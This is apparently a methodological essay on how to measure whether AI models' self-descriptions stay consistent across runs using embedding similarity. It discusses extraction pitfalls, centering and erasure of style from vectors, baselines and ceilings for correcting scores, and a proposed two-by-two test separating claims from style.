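Suppose the greetings have no effect, the other two clauses have equal weight in the disclaimer formula, and the two statements about values have a cosine of 0.2. The full answers then score 0.60 whichever question was asked, because the embedder receives only the answers. If the clauses are labelled correctly, the content-only score is 0.20 for the question about values, where the answers differ, and 1 for the question about feelings, where they agree. An extractor that always deleted the disclaimer would give 0.20 for both questions, making a stable denial of feelings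 look unstable.

A disclaimer can also be part of an answer about something else. In "I have no feelings, so I don't really value anything", the first clause gives the reason for the second. Metropolitansky and Larson count context as missing from a claim only if restoring it would change a fact-checker's verdict. A researcher could use a similar test here and keep a clause whenever deleting it would change what a reader takes the answer to be.

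When a question is very open, there is no clear way to decide which words to compare. Any true statement about the model can answer "How would you describe yourself?", so "I have no feelings" is a legitimate reply, but it is also a stock phrase that the model may add to most answers about itself. The safest course is to calculate the similarity score twice, once with such clauses and once without.

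People can learn to label consistently, but it takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which of 6,490 sentences contained factual claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round. People may find it harder to agree on labels that depend on the question.

### How extraction can create agreement

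If every extract follows a template such as "Stance: denies. Reason: …", the repeated words may make the extracts look more similar than their claims are, as a shared disclaimer would. Counting the stances separately and removing the field names before embedding would avoid this.

The extractor's own style is harder to remove. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rewrote 300 personal stories. All three changed thirteen features of style in the same direction, for instance by using longer words and fewer first-person pronouns. The rewrites were also more alike than the originals. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, variation between texts fell in 45 of 58 stylistic features. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

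Rewriting can also move the embeddings of different texts in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared people's revisions of 86 student essays with revisions by three language models. People's revisions moved the essays slightly in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them a long way in one common direction. The shifts were substantial even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One essay argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. A grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps".

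Both studies used text written by people. Chatbots already write in a similar style to one another, so rewriting their self-descriptions may change them less. But reducing an answer to a dozen words leaves little room for anything that made it different from the others.

Lost hedges are a more direct threat. If the extractor dropped "might", five answers of "I might have something like feelings" and five of "I have feelings" would become ten identical claims. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that five language models changed the expressed certainty in 37.5 to 64 percent of cases when paraphrasing scientific findings. Across all the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Better prompts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

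Summaries lose other qualifications too. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), three of the ten models tested stated findings more broadly than the original text did in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. An extractor with the same tendency could turn "I sometimes notice something like interest in a problem" into "I have interests". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese videos mainly lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. "I guess" may therefore be more likely to disappear than "it is possible that".

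A separate category for hedges, such as the "uncertain" stance in Balani and Panda's template, preserves some of this information. But "I probably have feelings" and "I probably don't" could both fall into that category and appear to agree. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt to list the hedging phrases in a sentence precisely enough to reuse them in another sentence. Storing that list beside each claim would distinguish the two statements.

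### Checking an extractor

A simple first check is to extract the claim from one answer many times. Any variation among the results comes from the extractor. Let q be the average cosine between two extracts of the same answer. If the extraction errors are random and unrelated to each other, then for two different answers

observed cosine = q × cosine between their claims.

In the core-claim experiment, the mean similarity was 0.657 for questions about experience and 0.808 for philosophy. Suppose q was 0.80 for experience and 0.95 for philosophy, because the answers about experience were long and wandering and contained several possible core claims. Dividing by q would then give 0.82 and 0.85, removing most of the gap. These values of q are invented, but 30 repeated extractions from a few answers would provide real ones.

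Setting the extractor's temperature to zero makes its output repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word, as a model does at temperature zero, increased the distortion of certainty. A researcher can test the extractor at this setting by changing an irrelevant part of the answer, such as the greeting, and checking whether the extracted claim changes.

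A second extractor helps reveal errors that the first one makes every time. Two language models may not be independent enough to do this, since van Nuenen found that models from three companies shifted style in the same direction. A better second extractor would be a person, or a program that copies clauses without rewriting them.

To test whether the extractor keeps the differences that matter, a researcher can take an answer, reverse its main claim by hand, and write a third version that only weakens the claim, for example from "I do" to "I might". All three should produce different extracts. Cosine similarity is a poor way to check this, because a high score can't rule out a changed claim. Van Nuenen reports average cosines of 0.84 to 0.90 between stories and their rewrites, against 0.22 for random pairs, and takes this as evidence that the content survived. But Adeola's near-copies scored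 even higher despite an altered fact.

It is better to ask directly whether the answer supports the extract. Metropolitansky and Larson did this with a prompted language model, whose verdicts differed from their labels on 5 of 80 claims. An NLI model's verdicts differed on 12 or 32, depending on its configuration. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has ready-made questions for checking summaries, including one about whether a summary leaves out hedges such as "may" and so overstates a conclusion.

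Researchers also need to control for span length, since shorter texts can score differently whatever they claim. If one condition produces extracts of ten words and another of thirty, the researcher can limit the comparison to extracts of similar length. When comparing full answers with their content-only spans, the researcher can also score a random passage from each answer, equal in length to its span, to see how much of the change comes from shortening alone.

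Researchers should publish the full-text and content-only scores together. If the full-text score is high but the content-only score is much lower than the score for random passages of the same length, shared filler probably produced much of the apparent stability. If the content-only score is higher than the full-text score, the extractor may have removed differences in wording between answers that agree, or erased real differences in what the answers claim. The contradiction test helps distinguish these two cases.

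## Can style be removed from the embeddings?

Researchers can correct the vectors instead of editing the answers. They can subtract an average vector from every answer, remove the directions associated with a known feature such as a disclaimer, or switch to an embedder trained to respond less to style. All three methods have had some success with other kinds of text, but they are unproven on AI self-descriptions. Fan and colleagues tested their correction on bills, news and court cases, and Adeola used encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and stories. Each method can also remove part of a claim along with the style.

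### Subtracting an average

Centering means subtracting the average vector of a reference set from every answer's vector before calculating the cosines. It is meant to remove the common direction that makes even unrelated texts look alike.

Suppose an embedding vector has two coordinates, one for the assistant register and one for the claim. The claim coordinate is positive if the answer is that the model has preferences and negative if the answer is that it doesn't. Answer A is (0.96, 0.28), B is (0.96, −0.28) and C is (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. A and B have the same style but contradict each other, while C has the same claim as A in a plainer style.

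| Vector subtracted | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| (0.6, 0.28) | 0.54 | 0 |

The vector (0.6, 0) could be the average of the model's answers to unrelated questions, which share its register but don't mention preferences. Subtracting it makes A more similar to C, which agrees with A. The vector (0.6, 0.28) could be the average of other chatbots' answers to the same question, if most of them claim to have preferences. Subtracting this vector removes the claim from A's embedding, so A is again more similar to the answer that contradicts it.

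The reference set therefore determines what centering removes. If researchers use the ten answers themselves, they remove everything the answers share, including their claims. If they use other models' answers to the same question, they remove the topic and any claim that most models make. If a model always gave the usual denial, only small accidental differences between its answers would remain, and it could look unstable. The same model's answers to unrelated questions are a safer choice, although the shared topic of the self-descriptions would still raise their similarity score.

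### Raw and centered similarity among AI agents

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) reports similarities before and after centering for posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a social platform for such agents. The posts are not answers to questions about the agents themselves. Kopteva sampled them about every six hours in April and May 2026, sorted each sample into three age groups of up to 250 posts, and averaged the embeddings in each group. The table compares these averages between samples.

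| Reference subtracted | Consecutive samples | Samples about three to four days apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| One average for both months | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| A separate average for each month | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| A straight-line trend in each coordinate | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.08 |

Kopteva concludes that much of the raw similarity came from a common direction in the embedding space. Part of that direction may reflect content, because the platform has many near-identical automated posts, such as advertisements and commands for creating digital tokens. Kopteva stored only the averages, so nobody can exclude those posts and recalculate the figures.

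The drop from 0.96 to below 0.4 is a poor guide to what centering would do to single answers, because averaging alone could account for nearly all of the 0.96. Individual posts within a sample had an average cosine of only about 0.1. The earlier formula for averaging sentences also works for averaging posts, and it gives 0.97 for r = 0.1 and k = 250.

For single answers, let f be the squared length of the reference average. In a large reference set, this is about the same as the mean cosine between its members. If every answer has a dot product of f with that average, centering changes a cosine of c to

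(c − f) / (1 − f).

Centering lowers a cosine of 0.80 only to 0.78 when f is 0.1, as for the Moltbook posts, but to 0.58 when f is 0.52, the floor that Liu and Shu found for BGE on Reddit comments. The order of the pairs stays the same in both cases. It changes only when some answers lie closer to the reference average than others, as A and B do in the example.

Centering can also create patterns. When Kopteva subtracted each sample's average from the vectors for its three age groups, the resulting vectors were about 120 degrees apart, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, which matches the formula −1/(K − 1) when the number of vectors, K, is three. Kopteva therefore attributes the angle to the subtraction.

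### Erasing a labelled feature

Centering moves every vector by the same amount, so it leaves the difference between two groups of answers unchanged. If answers with a disclaimer lie in one region of the space and answers without one lie in another, the two groups will be just as far apart after centering. Linear erasure removes such differences, but it needs a label for each text.

Fan and colleagues used a method from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). That paper proves that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess exactly when every labelled group has the same average vector. The procedure makes the averages equal in four steps:

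1. Embed the documents and label each one with the feature to remove, such as its source or language.
2. Rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.
3. Find the directions in which the vectors vary with the label, and remove that part of each vector. A label with two values has only one such direction.
4. Undo the rescaling and add a constant vector that puts the overall average back where it was.

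Of all the linear corrections that remove the correlation with the label, this one moves the vectors the least. If there are two groups and the vectors already vary equally in every direction, it reduces to

corrected x = x − [(x − μ) · u] u

where μ is the average of all the vectors and u is a vector of length 1 that points from one group's average to the other's.

Fan and colleagues tried the procedure with ten embedders. The table shows how often a court summary's counterpart was its nearest neighbour.

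| Summaries | Embedder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | all-mpnet | 26% | 34% |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | all-mpnet | 72% | 78% |
| German and French | E5 large | 30% | 85% |
| German and French | MiniLM | 1% | 3% |

LexisNexis and Oyez both publish technical summaries, so there was less difference in style to remove. MiniLM hardly improved on German and French, probably because it was trained mainly on English text and doesn't place translations close together even before erasure. Erasure can't add information about content that the vectors lack.

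This limits how much erasing style could help distinguish opposite claims. In the earlier example, the part that encodes yes or no made up 4 percent of the vector's squared length, and reversing that part gave a cosine of 0.92. If style accounted for half of the squared length, removing all of it would double the yes-or-no share to 8 percent and lower the cosine only to 0.84.

To check for side effects, Fan and colleagues applied the corrections they had fitted on bills, newspapers and court cases to other search tasks. No score on the legal and news searches fell by more than 0.01. They also tried removing the single direction in which the vectors vary most, which requires no labels. This sometimes helped and sometimes did worse than no correction, and it sharply lowered the scores on the other tasks.

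### Which labels would a study of self-descriptions use?

| Label | Answers needed | What the correction might also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer present or absent | Some with a disclaimer and some without | Denials of experience, if they usually come with a disclaimer |
| Source model | Answers from several models | Any claim that one model makes consistently and the others don't |
| Length band, such as under 50, 50 to 150 and over 150 words | Answers in every band | Claims that appear only in long answers |

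Erasure works only if the label varies across the answers. If all ten answers open with the same disclaimer, researchers can't find the disclaimer's direction in the embeddings unless they add answers without it.

Labelling the source model creates a different problem. *LEACE* proves that all the models would have the same average vector after erasure. If one model always says it has preferences and another always denies it, erasure would remove that disagreement along with the difference in their styles. Researchers could avoid this by fitting the erasure on the models' answers to unrelated questions and then applying it to the self-descriptions.

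Length is hard to remove completely. Linear erasure gives short and long answers the same average vector, but the long answers could still cluster more tightly around it, which would keep the cosines between them higher. More generally, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear methods can still recover a feature after linear erasure.

All these corrections also need more data than a typical set of repeated answers provides. Fan and colleagues got no improvement on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. With ten answers and hundreds of coordinates, much of the apparent difference between two groups could be due to chance.

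### When disclaimers and denials go together

The main objection to erasure is that a stylistic feature may be correlated with the claim an answer makes. Suppose a model answers "Do you have experiences?" 100 times, and 50 of the answers begin "As an AI language model". Of those 50, 40 deny having experiences and 10 affirm it. Of the other 50, 10 deny it and 40 affirm it. Suppose also that each answer's vector has one coordinate for the opening phrase and one for the claim, which is 1 for affirming and −1 for denying.

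The average claim is −0.6 among answers with the phrase and 0.6 among answers without it. Erasure subtracts each group's average from every answer in that group to make the two averages equal.

| Answer | Number | Claim before | Claim after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, denies | 40 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Phrase, affirms | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| No phrase, denies | 10 | −1 | −1.6 |
| No phrase, affirms | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |

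The gap between the most common denial and the most common affirmation shrinks from 2 to 0.8. Two denials used to have the same value but now differ by 1.2 if only one has the phrase. If every denial had the phrase and no affirmation did, all 100 claims would become 0, and the corrected vectors would not show that the model contradicts itself half the time.

Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation that content and the unwanted feature are uncorrelated, and they acknowledge that the correction may distort the content if they are correlated. Their tests on other search tasks wouldn't reveal this distortion, because those tasks don't depend on the difference between affirming and denying experience. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that linear erasure also removes useful information. It adds that earlier attempts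 to keep more of that information lost the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the erased feature.

Researchers can break the correlation between a phrase and what the answers claim by using a separate set of answers only to fit the correction. They write each answer in two versions, one with the phrase and one without, so that denials and affirmations are equally common in both groups. The average embeddings of the two groups then differ only because of the phrase.

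Evidence from style classifiers supports this design. *Style or Content?* (2026) trained classifiers on texts whose content overlapped to varying degrees across styles, then tested whether a classifier's vector for a text could be used to find its counterpart in another style. The search succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the training texts had no overlap, so the classifiers had encoded a lot of content. Full overlap reduced the success rate to less than 10 percent, although the classifiers still identified style accurately.

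Whether a sentence such as "I have no feelings" is style or content depends on the question being asked, so balanced data can't settle it. Wibisono and Wang (2026) face a similar choice in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* with university course descriptions, whose style may vary with the subject. In their method, the user decides what counts as content before the analysis begins.

### Training an embedder to respond to facts

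Adeola retrained a small embedder to give less weight to style and more to facts. It was trained on 83,263 sets like those described earlier, each with an original, a faithful rewrite and an altered near-copy. A Mistral language model altered the facts, for example by swapping names, changing numbers, or reversing cause and effect. Training rewarded the embedder when it placed the original closer to the faithful rewrite than to the altered copy.

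| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of original and faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Mean cosine of original and altered copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Share of sets in which the faithful rewrite scored higher | 0.4% | 29.4% |
| Mean cosine of the same content in different styles, separate collection | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Mean cosine of sentence pairs with entailment | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Mean cosine of sentence pairs with a contradiction | 0.30 | 0.80 |

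The embedder became much less sensitive to style, but its response to facts improved less. The faithful rewrite now has the higher average cosine, but the altered copy still scores higher in about 71 percent of the sets. A minority of sets with large gaps must be raising the average.

The last two rows matter most for self-descriptions. Contradictory sentences moved much closer together, and the gap between entailment and contradiction fell from 0.22 to 0.08. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the vectors to tell the two apart also fell, from 87 to 70 percent. On this evidence, the retrained embedder would be worse than the original at detecting whether a model affirms an experience in one run and denies it in another.

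It also penalises omissions. Experts gave one summary of a football story full marks for consistency with the article, but its cosine with the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after retraining, apparently because the summary left out details. Two compatible self-descriptions could also lose similarity if one covered training and memory and the other only training. Shared names can raise similarity. The cosine for a summary with false claims about Liverpool footballers rose from 0.41 to 0.89, which suggests that two answers naming the same company and model might score as similar even if they said different things about them.

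The embedder may have learned to favour the style of the rewrites as well as their facts, because only the faithful texts in the training data were in a new style. Length is a less likely explanation. Before retraining, longer rewrites did worse against the altered copies (a correlation of −0.43), but afterwards the correlation was close to zero. Adeola didn't have people check the generated texts, and calls the result a "soft factual fingerprint", not a general measure of factuality.

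### Do style embeddings contain only style?

Researchers could also measure style separately with a style embedder, which should place texts written in the same manner close together whatever they are about. If ten self-descriptions were very similar under such an embedder, style would be a plausible cause of a high similarity score from an ordinary embedder. This reasoning fails if the style embedder also responds to content, because shared claims would then raise the style score.

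Older style embedders learned from texts by the same author. Authors often return to the same subjects, so these embedders can confuse style with content. To separate style from content, *STYLEDISTANCE* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 100 pairs of near-exact paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as formality, contractions and the active voice. The embedder learned to place sentences with the same feature but different content close together, and paraphrases that differed in that feature far apart.

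They then tested whether the embedder would match a given sentence to one in the same style or to one with the same content in another style. An embedder that responded only to style would choose the same-style sentence nearly every time. Two versions of the new embedder chose it in 29 and 31 percent of cases, so content still outweighed style about 70 percent of the time. The best earlier style embedder they tested chose it in 22 percent. Both new versions got more than 70 percent right on formality but only about 20 percent on contractions, so a style score might be more useful for detecting a shared formal tone than for other habits of the assistant register.

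*Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) found an almost perfect correlation between StyleDistance and an author embedder called SADIRI in how their variance is distributed across their main directions. This hints that training for independence from content may not make an embedder very different, but it is weak evidence of leakage, since two embedders can have similar variance profiles and still encode different things. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls the separation of style and content an open question and cites research that found it difficult to transfer an author's style to a text without changing its content.

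## What should a similarity score be compared with?

If ten answers to "How would you describe yourself?" have a mean pairwise similarity of 0.8, that figure alone doesn't show whether they agree. Some embedders score unrelated texts at about 0.8. Even with an embedder that scores unrelated texts near 0, the answers would resemble each other because they respond to the same question. The score should be compared with the score for answers that have the same style and topic but wouldn't be expected to make the same claims.

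Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, show that a high similarity score can be misleading without a baseline. They had five small open-weight models answer questions from Reddit and compared the answers with users' replies. One of their measures was BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by cosine similarity. The scores were between 85 and 87 percent, but randomly paired questions and answers scored only 1 to 3 points lower.

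Tacheny proposes converting each embedder's cosines into human ratings. For each of six embedders, Tacheny fitted an increasing function to 5,749 sentence pairs that people had rated, then tested it on new pairs. Among pairs with an uncalibrated cosine of at least 0.8, people had rated 29 to 73 percent equally high, depending on the embedder. Among pairs with a calibrated score of at least 0.8, the share was 79 to 86 percent.

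Calibration makes embedders easier to compare, but it doesn't separate claims from style. The calibration function never reverses the order of two pairs, so a disclaimer that raises the cosine also raises the calibrated score. The calibrated values didn't match human ratings on two other collections, probably because the annotators had followed different instructions. A researcher would therefore need human ratings of self-descriptions to calibrate on.

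### What each baseline leaves in

An unrelated-answer baseline is the mean similarity between answers that are not expected to make the same claim. Ideally, two baseline answers would share everything that two self-descriptions share except their claims. Real baselines fall short of this ideal in different ways.

| Baseline pairs | What they share, as two self-descriptions would | Confound left in the comparison |
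|---|---|---|
| One model's answers to two different questions about itself | The model's style, its usual disclaimers, and the model as a topic | The words and narrower topic of the question |
| One model's answers to two questions about other subjects | The model's style and layout | The question's words and topic, and disclaimers that appear only in self-descriptions |
| Different models' answers to the same question | The question's words and topic, and the style common to chatbots | The model's own style, disclaimers and typical length |
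| Unrelated answers of equal length, both with or both without a disclaimer | Length and disclaimers | The question's words and topic, and the model's style if the answers come from different models |

A baseline can also remove too much. A model might mention that it is software trained on text no matter what it is asked about itself. That claim would raise the baseline and make the model's self-description look less stable than it is.

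Comparing a model's answers with other models' answers measures how distinctive its self-description is, rather than how stable it is. If ten models all describe themselves as helpful software every time they are asked, answers from different models will be nearly as similar as answers from the same model. The comparison would then show almost no stability, even though all ten models are perfectly stable.

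Distinctive self-descriptions may be rare. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of twelve models from six companies and laboratories, concludes that models' self-descriptions are generic. The study tests whether self-descriptions predict behaviour and doesn't use embedding similarity, but one of its controls, questions with a generic subject, would be easy to adapt. A researcher could ask the same model, "How would a typical AI assistant describe itself?" If the answers were as similar to the model's self-descriptions as those self-descriptions were to each other, the self-descriptions would be generic, though they could still be stable.

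People's answers can serve as a baseline for ordinary prompts. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, answers from one model had a mean similarity of 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and people's answers to the same prompts 0.657. This comparison wouldn't work for "What are you?", because people would describe themselves as human. Asking them to answer as a chatbot would keep the topic the same, but they might imitate a chatbot's disclaimers.

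Matching for length is simpler. Krishnappa and colleagues shuffled each model's answers so that every question received the answer to a different question. The real and shuffled sets contained the same answers, so they had the same lengths and style. The researchers also dropped every question that any model answered with a disclaimer such as "as an AI", which removed about 23 percent of the questions. A study of self-descriptions can't drop those questions, so it would have to match the disclaimers instead.

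With cosine similarity, the real pairs scored about two standard deviations higher than the shuffled ones, but the five models differed from each other by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A score can be far above its baseline and still be of little use for ranking models. However, the models may have been about equally good, since three language models acting as judges found only weak differences between them.

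### Different ideas in answer to one question

The interpretation of a whole study can depend on its baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that one model's answers to an open-ended prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

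In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the answers of 43 of the same models. They looked for answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. For 50 prompts, they sorted the answers by clustering their embeddings. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and assign it to an idea.

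| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore came from answering the same prompt. Across all same-prompt pairs in the original study, similarity exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as it did across the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remained.

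Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a model's own style contributed almost nothing to similarity when the prompts differed. The median similarity was 0.111 for pairs of answers from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models. They point out that style may still have an effect among answers on the same topic. But their result suggests that a model's answers about other subjects are a weak baseline for its self-descriptions, since those answers may score little above the floor even if the model has a strong style.

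The average similarity between different ideas also depends on the question, ranging from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 labelled prompts. Without a separate baseline for each question, ranking questions by raw score can give the wrong order. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors, the mean similarity was about 0.68 for metaphors about hope and about 0.65 for metaphors about travel. In a labelled sample, though, the most common idea accounted for 42 percent of the travel metaphors and only 24 percent of the hope metaphors.

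A baseline could also supply the missing threshold in Perrier and Bennett's consistency score. A researcher might set it at the similarity that only 5 percent of the different-claim pairs exceed. Using unrelated pairs instead would give a much lower threshold, which many pairs of answers with different claims would pass.

Pairs of self-descriptions that make different claims are hard to find. A model that always makes the same claims produces none, so someone would have to write them.

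### Correcting the score for a baseline

Let s be the mean pairwise similarity of the self-descriptions and b the baseline. The baseline-corrected score is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

The corrected score is (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the similarity among the self-descriptions and b is the similarity among the baseline answers. It is 0 when the self-descriptions are no more alike than the baseline answers, and 1 when all their vectors point the same way. Suppose model A has s = 0.82 and b = 0.70, while model B has s = 0.65 and b = 0.30. A's corrected score is 0.12/0.30, or 0.40, and B's is 0.35/0.70, or 0.50, so B ranks higher after the correction even though its raw score is lower.

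*BERTScore* (2019) uses the same formula, but only to make scores easier to read. Its b comes from a million random pairs of sentences for each language and embedding model. Every system being compared has the same b, so the correction can't change their ranking, whereas the order of A and B reverses because each has its own b.

The formula follows from the earlier split of each vector into a fixed part and a remainder. If b is the fixed part's share of the squared length, the corrected score is the average cosine between the remainders. The correction removes the fixed part completely if the baseline answers contain the same fixed part and the average cosine between their remainders is zero.

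The idealised disclaimer model shows the effect of baseline answers that lack part of the disclaimer. If the disclaimer share is 0.5 and the claims have a cosine of 0.2, self-descriptions score 0.60. In this example, the claims in the baseline answers are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.

| Baseline answers with the disclaimer | b | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.125 | 0.54 |
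| None | 0 | 0.60 |

Only the baseline in which every answer has the disclaimer recovers the 0.2. So even the same model's answers about cooking or history could be a poor baseline for its self-descriptions.

Corrected scores calculated from published averages also vary widely with the baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model, which becomes 0.58 with people's answers as the baseline and 0.43 with other models' answers. Under the embedder that Schaeffer and colleagues used, a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.78 with unrelated prompts as the baseline and 0.33 with different ideas about the same prompt.

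Researchers can calculate the baseline instead of measuring it when a program can compare the answers exactly. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which models gave the next number in a sequence and, in a separate conversation, the rule behind the sequence. GPT-4's two answers matched 82 percent of the time. Valid answers picked at random would have matched 15 percent of the time, so the score corrected for chance is 0.79. Researchers can't calculate chance agreement this way for free-text answers, which have no comparable list of possibilities.

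### A realistic maximum

The corrected score treats 1 as the maximum, but answers with exactly the same claims rarely reach it because their wording differs. A paraphrase ceiling, c, is the mean similarity between answers and paraphrases that keep every claim. Replacing the 1 with this ceiling gives

(s − b) / (c − b).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, s | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Baseline, b | 0.70 | 0.30 |
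| Ceiling, c | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Corrected with a maximum of 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Corrected with the ceiling | 0.60 | 0.58 |

A now scores higher than B again, but this depends on a small difference in c. If the paraphrases had a similarity of 0.92 instead of 0.90, A would score 0.55 and B 0.56. In van Nuenen's study, rewritten stories had average cosines between 0.84 and 0.90 with the originals, so the choice of paraphraser could easily change the ceiling by that much.

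Errors in the baseline or the ceiling matter more for A than for B, because the two values are only 0.20 apart for A and 0.60 apart for B. For example, lowering the baseline by 0.02 raises A's corrected score from 0.40 to 0.44 and B's from 0.50 to 0.51.

Researchers should publish s, b and c separately and describe how they obtained the baseline and the paraphrases. A reader who sees only 0.60 and 0.58 can't tell that A's answers are much more alike than B's, or that most of A's similarity also appears in answers that make different claims.

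The ceiling should come from paraphrases of the model's own answers. If another language model writes them, it is better to compare each original with its paraphrase than to compare two paraphrases, which might share the paraphraser's style. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase makes the same claims as the original. Adeola cites a study by Babakov and colleagues in which a measure based on natural language inference (NLI) agreed best with people's judgments of whether a rewrite had kept the content.

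A score can exceed the ceiling. If A repeated itself almost word for word and s rose to 0.95, its score would be 1.25. That would mean its wording varied less than the paraphrases' did, not that its claims were more stable. Contradictory statements can also exceed the ceiling if they differ by only a word or two.

### Ranking pairs instead of measuring gaps

Researchers can avoid choosing a maximum by measuring how often a same-question pair scores higher than an unrelated pair. Comparing each of the 45 pairs from ten self-descriptions with each of 100 unrelated pairs gives 4,500 comparisons. If the self-description pair scores higher in 4,050 of them, the fraction, called the AUC, is 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.50. The AUC stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the pairs in order, including Tacheny's calibration.

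The share of comparisons in which self-descriptions score higher than unrelated pairs doesn't show how much higher they score. If all the unrelated pairs score below 0.2, sets of self-descriptions with cosines around 0.4 and around 0.9 both get a perfect 1. With the unrelated prompts that Schaeffer and colleagues used, even answers expressing different ideas would score higher than the unrelated pairs in nearly every comparison.

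The AUC also depends on the spread of the similarities. Suppose they are normally distributed around the means given for A and B, with standard deviations of 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. The AUC would then be 0.96 for A and 0.89 for B, although B has the larger gap between s and b.

A stricter test compares same-idea pairs with different-idea pairs from the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues did this using the ideas Claude Fable 5 assigned. In the median prompt, the same-idea pair had the higher cosine similarity 73 percent of the time. With the clustered answers the figure was 78 percent, but that result is partly circular because the clusters came from the same embeddings. Cosine similarity therefore gives some indication of whether two answers express the same idea, but it is often wrong about a particular pair.

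### Testing the measure with rewritten answers

None of these corrections can fix a score that depends mainly on style. A researcher can check for this problem with a two-by-two test, which varies claims and style separately. The researcher starts with a real answer, such as "As an AI, I don't have preferences of my own", and writes four versions of it for comparison.

| | Same style | Different style |
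|---|---|---|
| Same claim | As an AI, I lack personal tastes. | Likes and dislikes? None here. |
| Different claim | As an AI, I hold personal tastes. | Likes and dislikes? Plenty here. |

The versions with a different claim should change about as many words as the versions with the same claim. Otherwise differences in wording would distort the result, as Frias found in many tests of negation.

The researcher then calculates each version's similarity to the original and averages over many answers. The effect of claims is the average of the two same-claim scores minus the average of the two different-claim scores, and the effect of style is calculated the same way. The invented results below show two clear outcomes.

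| Version | Vindicates the score | Discredits the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim, same style | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same claim, different style | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Different claim, same style | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Different claim, different style | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Effect of claims | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Effect of style | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The middle two versions are the most informative because each changes either the claim or the style, but not both. A useful score should be higher for the same claim in a different style than for a different claim in the same style. In Adeola's tests, the base embedder gave the different claim in the same style the higher score.

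If differences in claims affected the score a lot when answers shared a style but only a little when their styles differed, the score might work for comparing repeated answers from one model but not for comparing two versions of a chatbot with different styles.

The test also provides the baseline, b, from its different-claim, same-style version and the ceiling, c, from its same-claim, same-style version. It therefore supplies different-claim pairs even for a very stable model, for which they are otherwise hard to find.

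No published study seems to have run all four parts of this test on AI self-descriptions. The closest precedent is Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They had crowdworkers write sets of responses that varied in both wording and content. Each worker then chose one response and rephrased it five times, producing a set that varied in wording but not in content. Human ratings separated the two kinds of set better than neural measures did. All the neural measures did substantially worse on a subset of 3,000 examples chosen so that variety in wording did not predict variety in content, which means that part of their success had come from wording.

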